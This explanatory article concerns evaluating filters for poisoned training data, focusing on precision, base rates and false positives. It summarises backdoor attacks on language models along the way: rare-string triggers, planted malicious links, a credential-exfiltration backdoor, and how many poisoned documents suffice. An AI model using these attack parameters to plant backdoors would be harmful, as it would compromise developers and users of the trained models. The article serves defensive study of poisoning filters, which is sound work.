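# Evaluating filters for poisoned training data: precision, base rates and the loss of clean data

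## What does a poisoned-sample filter do, and how is it scored?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker plants or alters some training examples and relies on someone else to train on them, so they don't need access to the model. The aim is very often a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a rare word, a set phrase or a particular sentence structure. The model behaves as usual on all other inputs, so ordinary testing gives little sign of the backdoor.

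Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) built a typical poisoned dataset in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*. They started with a set of factual questions and answers, inserted odd letter strings such as "cf" and "mn" as triggers into a tenth of the questions, and ended the matching answers with an invitation to click on a malicious link. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an openly available language model, on this dataset. (Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller dataset and for a particular purpose.) The model produced the planted ending for 99% of the questions that contained a trigger, and it answered 63% of ordinary questions correctly.

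Some attacks need no trigger. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) made models favour a chosen target, such as the United Kingdom, by fine-tuning them on short answers after removing every detectable reference to that target. Attacks can also work with few poisoned examples. In an early experiment on images, described in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) corrupted as few as 250 of 50,000 training images, and the network then misclassified more than 90% of the test images that carried their mark.

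A poisoned example, or poison, is a training example that an attacker has planted or altered. All other examples are clean. A poisoned-sample filter tries to remove the poisons before the model learns from them. The share of poisons in the dataset is the base rate, which many papers call the poisoning rate.

### Score, threshold, delete, train

*Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the task in general terms. The defender has a mixture of clean and poisoned examples without knowing which is which. A detection rule assigns 0 or 1 to every example, and the defender keeps only those with a 0 and trains the model on them with its usual loss. The rule usually gives each example a suspicion score and assigns a 1 if the score is above a threshold the defender chooses.

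The image filter of Tran and colleagues follows this order closely, except that it starts by training a network on the poisoned data. For every image with a given label, it takes the network's internal representation R(x), a vector of numbers from one of the later layers, and subtracts the average vector for that label. It then finds the direction v along which these centred vectors vary most. An image's score is ((R(x) − average) · v)², its squared distance from the average along that direction. The filter deletes the highest scorers under each label, and a new network is trained from scratch on the rest. The method works when the backdoor leaves a strong signal in the representations, because the poisons then shift v towards themselves and lie far from the average along it. CUBE, a filter that Wu and colleagues tested on language models, also uses internal representations but groups them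 into clusters.

Other filters score an example by its gradient, the change to the model's parameters that training on that example would cause. GraCeFul, Wu and colleagues' own filter, computes this gradient for the model's last layer only, compresses it to 32 numbers, sorts the examples into two clusters and discards the smaller one. Influence methods, which are closely related, estimate how much each training example contributed to the model's behaviour on chosen test inputs. A poisoned example should stand out when those inputs show the planted behaviour. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that these methods detected poisoned instructions well when the attack had a single trigger, but much less well as the number of triggers grew. A plain comparison of representations worked better with multiple triggers.

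A filter can also use a second language model as a judge, which reads each example and decides whether it looks like part of an attack. Draganov and colleagues used GPT-5.1-mini for two versions of this judge. The basic version looked for suspicious themes in 1,000 examples, then removed every example that matched them. The second version received a full description of the attack, including its target, which no real defender would have. Other filters rely on simple statistics of the text. ONION, for example, deletes one word at a time and measures how much the sentence's perplexity (its unpredictability under a language model) falls. A large drop suggests that the word does not belong there.

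The choice of threshold matters as much as the score, and papers handle it very differently. *Cordyceps* (2026) ran an adapted ONION on 500 examples known to be clean and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of their scores, so that about 5% of clean examples would score above it. That is sensible for a 5% target, which leaves 25 examples above the threshold, but 500 examples are too few for a 0.1% target, where the expected number is half an example. The share of clean data that a threshold flags also varies between datasets. Draganov and colleagues calibrated a word-frequency filter to flag 5% of one clean dataset, and it flagged 3.6% of another.

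Clustering filters have no threshold that the defender can move in this way, and some delete examples whether or not there is an attack. GraCeFul, for example, always discards the smaller cluster. The filter of Chen and colleagues first sets aside responses that differ sharply from those of a small reference model. It then clusters these suspicious responses by their wording and keeps only the loosest cluster, assuming that poisons resemble one another. On poisoned data, it flagged 0.0% of the clean examples in their main tests. On datasets with no poisons, it flagged 4.7% of one translation set, almost nothing in another and 9.4% of a question-answering set. I would judge these losses more harshly than Chen and colleagues do if the filter were meant for routine use, since most datasets a defender checks may well contain no attack.

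### Measures taken on the dataset

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples, 50 of them poisoned, and a filter flags 90% of the poisoned examples and 2% of the clean ones.

| | Flagged and deleted | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 45 (true positives, TP) | 5 (false negatives, FN) | 50 |
| Clean | 19 (false positives, FP) | 931 (true negatives, TN) | 950 |
| All | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

Four of the standard measures come straight from these counts:

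- Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of all poisons that the filter flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 45 / 50 = 90%.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of all clean examples that the filter flags by mistake: FP / (FP + TN) = 19 / 950 = 2%.
- Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisons: TP / (TP + FP) = 45 / 64 = 70%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 90 / 114 = 0.79.

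Recall is computed only over poisons and the FPR only over clean examples. Neither depends on the proportion of poisons in the dataset, but precision falls as poisons become rarer. Accuracy is of little use here, because a filter that flags nothing would be 95% accurate on this dataset. The base rate after filtering is also useful. It falls from 5% to about 0.5%, with five poisons left among 936 examples.

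Recall on its own is not very informative, since a filter can reach 100% by deleting everything. When Chen and colleagues tested ONION with its threshold set to zero on a translation dataset with rare-word triggers, it flagged every poison but also 76.5% of the clean examples. Its F1 was 0.07, which at 100% recall implies a precision of about 4%. Low recall also has to be compared with FPR, because a filter that picked examples at random would have a recall equal to its FPR. On the pro-United-Kingdom data of Draganov and colleagues, the basic word-frequency filter had a recall of 5.1% and an FPR of 3.6% on their clean data, so it did hardly better than chance. The same filter flagged every poison in an older attack that used a made-up trigger word, with an FPR of 0.0%.

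AUROC and AUPRC avoid the choice of a threshold by summarising all of them at once. The ROC curve plots recall against the FPR as the threshold moves from the strictest setting to the loosest, and AUROC is the area under it. An equivalent definition is easier to picture:

AUROC = P(score of a random poison > score of a random clean example), with ties counting one half.

The example dataset has 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs of one poisoned and one clean example. An AUROC of 0.95 means the poisoned example has the higher score in 45,125 of them. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A high AUROC can be misleading because it includes performance at thresholds that no defender would use.

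AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. To compute it, one goes down the list from the most suspicious example to the least and adds up precision times the gain in recall at each step:

AUPRC = Σ (recallₖ − recallₖ₋₁) × precisionₖ

Recall rises only when the next example on the list is a poison, so the AUPRC is the average of the precision at each poison's rank. Random scores give an AUPRC of roughly the base rate, here 0.05, so interpreting an AUPRC requires knowing the base rate of the test data.

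Some papers instead report recall at a fixed removal budget, which is the share of all poisons that fall within a fixed top percentage of scores. In *f-INE* (2025), researchers planted biased instructions about Joe Biden in an instruction-tuning dataset and ranked all the examples by influence. The top 20% contained more than 60% of the biased instructions, compared with 44% for LESS, an earlier method, and an average of 20% for a random ranking. The ranking is better, but a defender using this cutoff would still delete a fifth of the dataset and, if recall is close to 60%, leave more than a third of the poisons in place.

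### Measures taken on the trained model

The measures so far assess how well the filter finds poisoned samples in the dataset. The defender ultimately cares about the model, and a second set of measures assesses that by training a model on the filtered data and testing it.

The main measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. When measured on a model trained on filtered data, it is called the residual attack success. For a classifier, the ASR is usually the share of triggered test inputs that the model gives the attacker's target label. *BITE* (2022), a text attack, left out test inputs whose true label was already the target, because a correct prediction on those would count as a successful attack. For a model that writes free text, the evaluator has to decide what counts as success, and the ASR depends on that choice.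 Wu and colleagues required an exact match with the planted response, so their ASR is a lower bound. Draganov and colleagues asked 50 variants of "Name your favourite ..." and counted the answers in two ways. GPT-4.1, after fine-tuning on pro-Stalin data with a random tenth removed, named Stalin in 33% of its answers, and Stalin or a closely related entity in 55%.

The other measure is utility, or how well the model does its ordinary task. For a classifier, this is accuracy on clean inputs. For translation, Chen and colleagues used ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap between the model's output and a reference text.

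The two sets of measures can disagree. ONION cut the attack success rate from 91.8% to 0.0%, but it also deleted three quarters of the clean translation examples, and ROUGE-1 fell from 52.4 to 47.3. Attack success alone would not have shown that loss. In the same experiments, Chen and colleagues tried back-translation, which keeps every example but translates the input into another language and back. When the triggers were pairs of interjections, it removed the trigger from 98.7% of the poisons, yet the attack still succeeded 72.4% of the time. Back-translation had changed only the inputs and left the malicious responses in the training data.

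Papers on backdoor defences often don't report accuracy on clean inputs. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed 183 papers on defences of all types, with images the most common domain. About 65% of the papers from AI conferences and 80% of those from security conferences reported the attack success rate, but only about 48% and 39%, respectively, reported clean accuracy.

### Why the target is not always zero

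An attack success rate can overstate the damage the poisons did, because a model trained only on clean data can also give the attacker's answer by mistake. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens. They trained pairs of text classifiers, one on clean data and one on partly poisoned data, and tested both on the same triggered sentences.

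One attack rewrites sentences into a fixed syntactic structure. On a dataset of film reviews labelled positive or negative, its success rate was 98.18% on a poisoned BERT (a language model that researchers often use for classification) and 25.46% on a clean one. An LSTM, an older type of network, reached 47.59% when trained only on clean data. The gap between clean and poisoned models was far smaller for attacks that rewrite text in the style of poetry or the Bible. On a hate-speech dataset with poetry as the trigger, the clean BERT scored 88.55% and the poisoned one 90.04%, so poisoning accounted for almost none of the attack's apparent success. For a simple inserted trigger on the film reviews, the clean BERT scored 8.92% and the poisoned one 100%.

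Shen and colleagues give two reasons. Rewriting a sentence can produce text unlike anything in the training data, and any classifier makes more errors on such text. By their test, 21.1% of the poetry-style film reviews were unlike the training data. Rewriting can also change the sentence's meaning so that the attacker's label becomes correct. The number of labels also matters. If there are only two, and the evaluator counts only inputs whose true label is not the attacker's, every mistake produces the attacker's label and counts as a success.

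They therefore propose the attack success rate difference:

ASRD = |ASR of the poisoned model − ASR of the clean-trained model|, on the same triggered test set.

The attack success rate of a model trained on clean data is the lowest rate a filter should be expected to reach. In the hate-speech case, a filter that deleted every poisoned example and no clean ones should still leave a rate near 88%. In the syntactic case with BERT, a residual rate of 27% would mean that almost nothing of the attack was left. When judging filters, it seems better to keep the sign of the difference between the filtered model's rate and the clean-trained rate, since a rate well below the clean-trained one may be a symptom of a damaged model. Tran and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2018, when they claimed success because their filter brought misclassification to within 1% of the rate of a network trained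 on clean images.

The floor is usually much lower when the planted behaviour is peculiar, since a clean model is unlikely to append one particular malicious link to its answers. In Draganov and colleagues' experiments, the models trained on clean data scored near zero. The researchers also ran a control that removed 10% of the examples at random, because deleting data can weaken an attack even if the filter can't identify the poisoned examples. On their pro-Catholicism data, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism in 64% of answers after the random deletion and in 66% after filtering by the judge with knowledge of the attack.

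## How rare are poisoned examples in the data a filter must search?

The example dataset in the previous section was 5% poisoned. That rate is common in backdoor research, but it may be far higher than the rate in a dataset someone has actually attacked. The real rate depends on how many poisoned examples an attack needs, how large the dataset is and how many examples the attacker can insert.

### The rates in published tests

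Abad and colleagues surveyed 183 defence papers and found that poisoning rates of 1% and 5% were the most common. One paper in twenty used 0.5%, and one in ten used 20%. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two datasets of small images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a 1% rate means 500 poisoned images and a 5% rate means 2,500.

Some attackers couldn't reach these rates. A clean-label attack leaves every label correct, so the attacker can alter only examples that already belong to the target class. Each class makes up 1% of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of equal size, and about 0.1% of ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes. When Abad and colleagues ran a clean-label attack on ImageNet-1K, they could not match the poisoning rates of their other attacks even by poisoning every image in the target class.

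Tests on language models use similar or higher rates. Wu and colleagues used a rate of 10%. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) tested a defence at rates from 10% to 40%. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026), which concerns models that write code for designing chips, used rates from 1% to 10% and called this range realistic.

High poisoning rates are practical in experiments because testing a defence against an attack that fails anyway shows little. In *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, the attack succeeded 45.5% of the time on average at a 1% rate and 97.0% at 10%. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives another justification. An outsider who can reach only part of the data has to stay inconspicuous, which keeps the rate at about 5% or below, but a malicious model builder can poison as much as they like. That argument doesn't help much with filters, because a malicious builder would also be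 the one running the filter. The relevant attacker here is the outsider, and 5% may be more than an outsider needs.

### Experiments with a fixed number of poisons

The main evidence comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration that included the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. They studied pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, mostly from the public web. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter. The training data therefore ranged from 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest.

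Souly and colleagues used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at every model size. Each one consisted of the opening of an ordinary document, a trigger string and a stretch of random tokens, and was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The team also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of data, and ran every configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

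The measure of success was how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the text each model generated. An increase of 50 already meant visibly degraded text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data and 0.0035% of the smallest model's. But a filter usually scores whole documents, not tokens. If the clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest training set would hold about 155 million documents, and one in 620,000 would be poisoned.

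In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate between 0.1% and 5%. Attacks succeeded about equally often in models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples, whatever the poisoning rate. However, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when many of them fell into the same training batch (the group of examples behind a single update of the model). The researchers suspect that the attack requires a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data.

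Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to what a defender with an instruction dataset faces. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. Varying the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service to answer in German after a trigger. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

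A formula they fitted to the GPT-3.5-turbo results puts this compactly, with n for the size of the dataset and β for the number of poisons:

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Each additional poison multiplies the exponent by 0.9, which pushes the success rate towards 1, while the size of the dataset matters only through its logarithm. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples therefore adds only about five to the number of poisons needed for a given success rate, or three or four under the researchers' formula for Llama. They caution that many other formulas would fit their data about as well, so it would be unwise to extend these to datasets of many millions of examples.

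The training settings mattered far more than the dataset size. With 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate (the size of each update) from the highest to the lowest setting tested raised the number of poisons needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. Putting all the poisons first and following them with enough clean fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate almost to zero.

The count of 250 is also specific to planting a simple behaviour during pretraining. When Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia models further to answer German questions in English, the language-switching backdoor almost vanished. An attacker who wants a backdoor in a finished assistant may need more than 250 poisoned examples.

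### Does the count or the share decide?

If an attack needs a fixed number of poisons, k, the base rate in a dataset of n examples is k/n, which shrinks as the dataset grows. At k = 250, it is 2.5% in a dataset of 10,000 and 0.025% in a dataset of a million. If an attack instead needs a fixed share of the data, the base rate stays the same, but the attacker needs more poisons in a larger dataset. At a required share of 1%, that means 100 poisons in the smaller dataset and 10,000 in the larger one. Testing a filter at a 1% base rate would then be realistic for any dataset size, but not if the attack needs a fixed number of poisons.

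An experiment can show whether the poisoning rate or the number of poisons matters only if it varies the amount of clean data separately from the number of poisons. If the dataset stays the same size, raising the rate from 1% to 10% also multiplies the number of poisons by ten, so either could explain the result.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, using 25 to 3,181 poisons and 795 to 3,181 clean examples. The planted behaviour was an extra command that sent the user's credentials to the attacker whenever the system date was in 2026. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisons met that standard, even though 750 poisons made up about 49% of the smallest mixture. Success became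 common from about 1,000 poisons, but showed no steady trend when the runs were grouped by the poisons' share of the data.

This supports the view that success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their proportion, but only over a narrow range. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, and every successful run had at least 750 poisons among at most 3,181 clean examples, so poisons made up at least 19% of the data in those runs. It remains unclear whether 1,000 poisons would install the same behaviour in a dataset of a million examples. The boundary between success and failure was also not sharp. At one combination of poisoned and clean examples, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

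*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) also replicates this result, using an attack that makes a fine-tuned model reproduce its training data almost word for word. The researchers kept the number of poisons at 100 and increased the dataset from 2,500 to 10,000 examples, which reduced the base rate from about 4% to 1%. The extraction rate stayed between 6.5% and 7.5% in one setting and between 6.0% and 6.3% in the other.

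Even where an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, the number needed varies. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), 15 poisoned examples, 2.7% of the data, reliably backdoored a 7-billion-parameter model, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model needed about 23. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model run a malicious command on its user's computer, and measured the result after all the later stages of training. With 2,500 poisoned documents, 0.0005% of the corpus, the model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of the test prompts. With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, it did so on 20% of them. The corpus size was fixed, so these results can't separate the effect of count from that of share, and each run used a single seed. They do suggest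 that 250 documents won't be enough for every behaviour.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can help the attacker. They fine-tuned a model on lists of numbers that a copy of the same model had written while instructed to answer in German. The prompts for these poisoned lists contained the name Michael. The model never answered in German after training on 5,000 poisoned lists alone, but after training on the same lists plus 100,000 clean ones, it answered in German to 72% of the test prompts that mentioned Michael. About 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones were enough for the effect to appear. The same share of poisoned lists could work in a large dataset and fail completely in a small one.

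Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression model as an explanation. With unlimited clean data of the same kind, the strength of the planted behaviour approaches

L = 1 / (1 + c/k)

where k is the number of poisons and c stands for the training's resistance to learning from the trigger. The resistance works as though the data held c extra examples with the trigger and ordinary answers. At their illustrative value of c = 1,500, 500 poisons give L = 0.25 and 5,000 give L = 0.77. The share of poisons doesn't appear in the formula at all. Once clean data has shown the model that the task alone doesn't call for German, the remaining obstacle is the number of examples that connect German with the trigger.

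The model leaves out some of the observed results. At very low poisoning rates, adding clean data weakened the effect again once the average batch held fewer than one poisoned example. That limit isn't general. In Souly and colleagues' GPT-3.5-turbo experiments, which processed one example at a time, poisoning still succeeded with fewer than 100 poisoned examples in 100,000.

There is also evidence that the share of poisoned examples matters. Draganov and colleagues found that the success of Phantom Transfer depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number. For preference data, in which people or models mark the better of two answers, Clarke and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Rando and Tramèr in which rates below about 5% failed to produce a backdoor that unlocked harmful answers in general. The share also matters if the attacker only wants to make the model worse.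 Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) did not test backdoors, but in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* they measured how much a model's perplexity on clean text rose with the poisoned share ε of its pretraining data. The relative increase followed a power law, roughly C·ε^a, with C and a depending on the model and the stage of training.

The split may arise because clean examples counteract some attacks more than others. A rare trigger appears only in the poisoned examples, so training on clean data does little to change how the model responds to it. When an attack is meant to change behaviour on ordinary inputs, every clean example with the normal answer works against it, so its effect shrinks as clean data is added. This would account for several of the results above, but not for the 5% in preference data, where the attack did use a trigger. For triggered backdoors planted by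 ordinary fine-tuning, experiments that separate the number of poisoned examples from their proportion suggest that the number matters more, and it would be risky for a defender to assume otherwise.

### Base rates in real datasets

Fine-tuning datasets differ in size by a factor of more than 60. Dolly has about 15,000 instructions and answers written by employees of the software company Databricks. Alpaca, which Draganov and colleagues used as a realistic instruction set, has 52,000 examples. The training mixture for Tülu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, has about 939,000. Among preference datasets, UltraFeedback covers about 64,000 prompts with ratings from a language model, and the training part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF has about 161,000 comparisons by crowdworkers.

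The table shows the base rate if 50, 250 or 1,000 of the examples in each dataset were poisons. The last column gives the number of poisons needed for a 5% rate.

| Dataset | Type | Examples | 50 poisons | 250 poisons | 1,000 poisons | Poisons at a 5% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Instructions | 15,000 | 0.33% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 750 |
| Alpaca | Instructions | 52,000 | 0.096% | 0.48% | 1.9% | 2,600 |
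| UltraFeedback | Preferences | 64,000 | 0.078% | 0.39% | 1.6% | 3,200 |
| HH-RLHF | Preferences | 161,000 | 0.031% | 0.16% | 0.62% | 8,050 |
| Tülu 3 mixture | Instructions | 939,000 | 0.0053% | 0.027% | 0.11% | 46,950 |

The usual test rates of 1% and 5% are plausible for small datasets. An attacker with 250 poisons in Dolly would exceed 1%, and one with 1,000 would exceed 5%. In Alpaca, 250 poisons come to just under 0.5%, the low rate that only one defence paper in twenty used. In the Tülu 3 mixture, they are one example in about 3,800, nearly 40 times rarer than in a test at 1%. Fifty poisons, which were nearly enough in the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments, would be nearly 200 times rarer than in that test.

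The preference rows are less certain because the count experiments above used ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, and the 5% result suggests that preference training may be harder to poison. If that threshold holds for larger datasets, the last column applies, and an attacker would need to poison about 8,000 comparisons in HH-RLHF.

### Who can insert examples, and how many?

Paid workers are the most direct route into fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often collect this data through outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of attacks through the web. If 100 workers produced the comparisons in HH-RLHF in equal parts, each would contribute about 1,600, or 1% of the dataset. A single dishonest worker could then supply more than enough poisons for most of the count-based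 attacks above, but not the 8,000 needed for a 5% share. Checks on each worker's output would reduce the number of poisons that worker could get into the dataset.

Attackers can tamper with much larger volumes of pretraining data through web pages. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of links to 400 million captioned images, for about $60. The attacker would poison these 40,000 examples by taking over web addresses on the list and changing what later users download. For text, Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. This would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining corpus, which is far more than 250 documents.

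An attacker can also insert poisoned examples through user conversations or ratings when a company trains on them. The number would depend on how many accounts the attacker can run and how much each account can contribute to the training set. Companies rarely publish either figure, so the base rate for this route is hard to estimate.

Finally, an attacker can publish a dataset and wait for others to include it in theirs. The Tülu 3 mixture combines many smaller collections, and an attacker who controlled one with 10,000 examples would control about 1% of the whole. The base rate then depends on where the defender applies the filter. If the attacker hid 250 poisons in that collection, the rate would be 2.5% within it and 0.027% in the full mixture. Filtering each collection separately gives the higher rate in the poisoned one, but the defender doesn't know which one that is, and every example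 flagged in the others is a false positive.

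## What share of the examples a filter flags are poisoned?

A filter's precision depends on three numbers: its recall r, its FPR f and the base rate π of the dataset. Poisons that the filter flags make up a share rπ of all examples, and clean examples that it flags by mistake make up a share f(1 − π). Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a flagged example is a poison by dividing the first share by the sum of the two:

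precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

With the first section's example values (π = 5%, r = 90%, f = 2%), the formula gives 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.019) = 70%, the same result as the count in that section.

Rearranging the formula separates the filter from the dataset:

precision / (1 − precision) = (r / f) × π / (1 − π)

The left side is the number of poisons per clean example among the flagged examples, and the last factor is the same ratio in the whole dataset. The filter affects the left side only through r/f, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio. Raising recall from 90% to 99% increases r/f by a tenth, while cutting the FPR from 1% to 0.1% increases it tenfold. When poisons are rare, precision therefore depends far more on the FPR than on recall.

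### One filter on 10 million examples

As an example, suppose a filter with 95% recall and a 1% FPR runs on two datasets of 10 million examples each. The first has a base rate typical of published tests, and the second has 250 poisoned examples, the number that was enough for the attack to work in the pretraining experiments of the previous section.

| | 500,000 poisons (5%) | 250 poisons (0.0025%) |
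|---|---|---|
| Poisons flagged | 475,000 | about 238 |
| Clean examples flagged | 95,000 | about 100,000 |
| Precision | 83% | 0.24% |

The filter distinguishes poisoned from clean examples equally well in both cases, but in the second it flags more than 400 clean examples for every poisoned one. The total number of flags doesn't reveal that an attack took place. On 10 million clean examples, the filter would flag 100,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 315 if its errors are independent, so 238 extra flags would be within normal variation.

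On smaller datasets, each with 250 poisoned examples, the same filter would have a precision of 62% (Dolly), 31% (Alpaca) and 2.5% (the Tülu 3 mixture).

The formula also works backwards, giving the FPR that a filter needs to reach a chosen precision p:

f = r × π / (1 − π) × (1 − p) / p

For a precision of 50% on the dataset with 250 poisons, the last factor is 1, so f is 0.95 × 250 / 9,999,750, or about 0.0024%. The filter could flag only one in every 42,000 clean examples, about 420 times fewer than it does now.

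Showing that a filter is this accurate takes a lot of clean data. Suppose it flags none of n clean test examples. If its true FPR is f, the probability of that result is (1 − f)ⁿ, or about e^(−fn), which drops to 5% when fn is about 3. The tester can then be 95% confident that the FPR is below 3/n, a bound known as the rule of three. For an FPR of 0.0024%, this requires about 126,000 clean examples with no false alarms, or about 200,000 with one. A filter that flags nothing in 5,000 clean examples, a typical size for language-model tests, could still have an FPR as high as 0.06%. At that rate, its precision on the 250-poison dataset would be below 4%.

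Computer security has the same problem, which Stefan Axelsson described in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Intrusion detection systems search records of computer activity for signs of a break-in, and nearly all the records are harmless. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate, more than the ability to recognise an attack, limits what such a system can achieve.

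### What published scores imply

Papers rarely report precision at a realistic base rate, but they usually report enough to calculate it. Some report only recall (r) and F1, in which case precision is F1 × r / (2r − F1).

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) report their results this way in *GradSentry*. Their filter looks at the gradient of the model's last layer, as GraCeFul does, but scores each example separately. The score measures how evenly the gradient's strength is spread across its 16 strongest directions. Poisoned examples should have a more even spread because they teach the model both the ordinary task and the response to the trigger. The filter then looks for a valley between two peaks in the distribution of scores and flags every example above it.

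The tests used Llama-2-7B, four attacks and four question-answering datasets with 3,401 to 5,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. GradSentry flagged every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of attack and dataset, for a recall of 100%, but the number of false alarms differed greatly between datasets. With rare-word triggers, its F1 was 99.80% on FreebaseQA, which works out to two false alarms among 4,500 clean examples, and 71.50% on WebQA, which works out to about 271 among 3,061.

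CUBE, a clustering filter used as a baseline, also flagged every poisoned example on FreebaseQA, but its F1 was 39.67%. That implies it wrongly flagged about 1,520 clean examples, a third of the clean data. Its false positive rate works out at between 9% and 48% across the 16 combinations.

The influence-function detector in Li's *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* (2025) scored perfectly on a small test. It measures each training example's influence on a set of test inputs, then measures it again after changing the inputs' meaning, for instance by putting "Not:" in front. An ordinary example's influence should reverse, while a poisoned example's should stay strong and keep its sign. A single change produced too many false alarms, so Li combined six.

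One version of the filter was tested on 1,000 film-review sentences, 33 of them poisoned, and flagged the examples whose influence varied most across the alterations. It caught all 33, but 17 of the 50 examples it flagged were clean, a precision of 66%. A stricter version flagged an example only when the results from different kinds of alteration agreed. Its recall was 91% and its precision was 100%.

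But that test had only 967 clean examples, so by the rule of three the true FPR could be as high as 0.31%. The published results are also inconsistent. Recall of 91% with no false alarms would mean three errors in 1,000 examples, but the table gives this version an accuracy of 95.0%, which would mean about 50.

Li also tested a single-alteration version on GSM8K, a set of about 7,500 school maths problems, after poisoning 1% of them. The "true poison rate" was 60% for the ten highest-ranked examples and 15% for the top 100. This rate is abbreviated TPR, but it measures precision, not the true positive rate (recall). The data contained about 75 poisons, so the 15 in the top 100 give a recall of about 20%.

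Chen and colleagues report an FPR of 0.0% for RFTC, their filter that combines a reference model with clustering. That figure is rounded to one decimal place, so the true FPR could be anything below 0.05%. The rounding hardly matters at a base rate of 2%, where precision would be at least 97%. But at a base rate of 0.01%, precision could be as low as 16%.

TellTale works on more kinds of data than the others. Gao, Peng and colleagues, in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, record the loss of every training example after each pass through the data. They keep the losses from after training has settled, compress them, convert them into frequencies with a Fourier transform and look for outliers. Almost any task has a loss, so they could test the filter on images, audio and text, and on estimating ages from photographs.

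The TellTale paper reports recall as "detection accuracy". On film reviews with 3% poisons, TellTale had a recall of 99.42% and an FPR of 0.17%, though the model was a small text classifier, not a large language model. Its results on CIFAR-10 images were almost the same. In one image test, the Narcissus attack needed to poison only 0.05% of CIFAR-10, or 25 images. TellTale found 96% of them with an FPR of 0.61%, so it flagged 24 poisons and about 305 clean images. Its precision at the poison rate tested was therefore about 7%.

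The table applies the formula to one or two tests of each filter. Figures in italics are calculated from the published scores. GradSentry and CUBE were tested on rare-word triggers, RFTC on a syntactic trigger, and TellTale on a small patch added to images. For the other triggers RFTC was tested on, the published F1 values fit a base rate about three times the stated one, perhaps because those attacks used three triggers each.

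| Filter and test data | Poisons / clean | Recall | FPR | Precision in the test | Precision at 0.1% | Precision at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSentry, FreebaseQA | 500 / 4,500 | 100% | *0.04%* | *99.6%* | *69%* | *18%* |
| GradSentry, WebQA | 340 / 3,061 | 100% | *8.9%* | *56%* | *1.1%* | *0.11%* |
| CUBE, FreebaseQA | 500 / 4,500 | 100% | *34%* | *25%* | *0.30%* | *0.03%* |
| Li's detector, first version, film reviews | 33 / 967 | 100% | *1.8%* | 66% | *5.4%* | *0.57%* |
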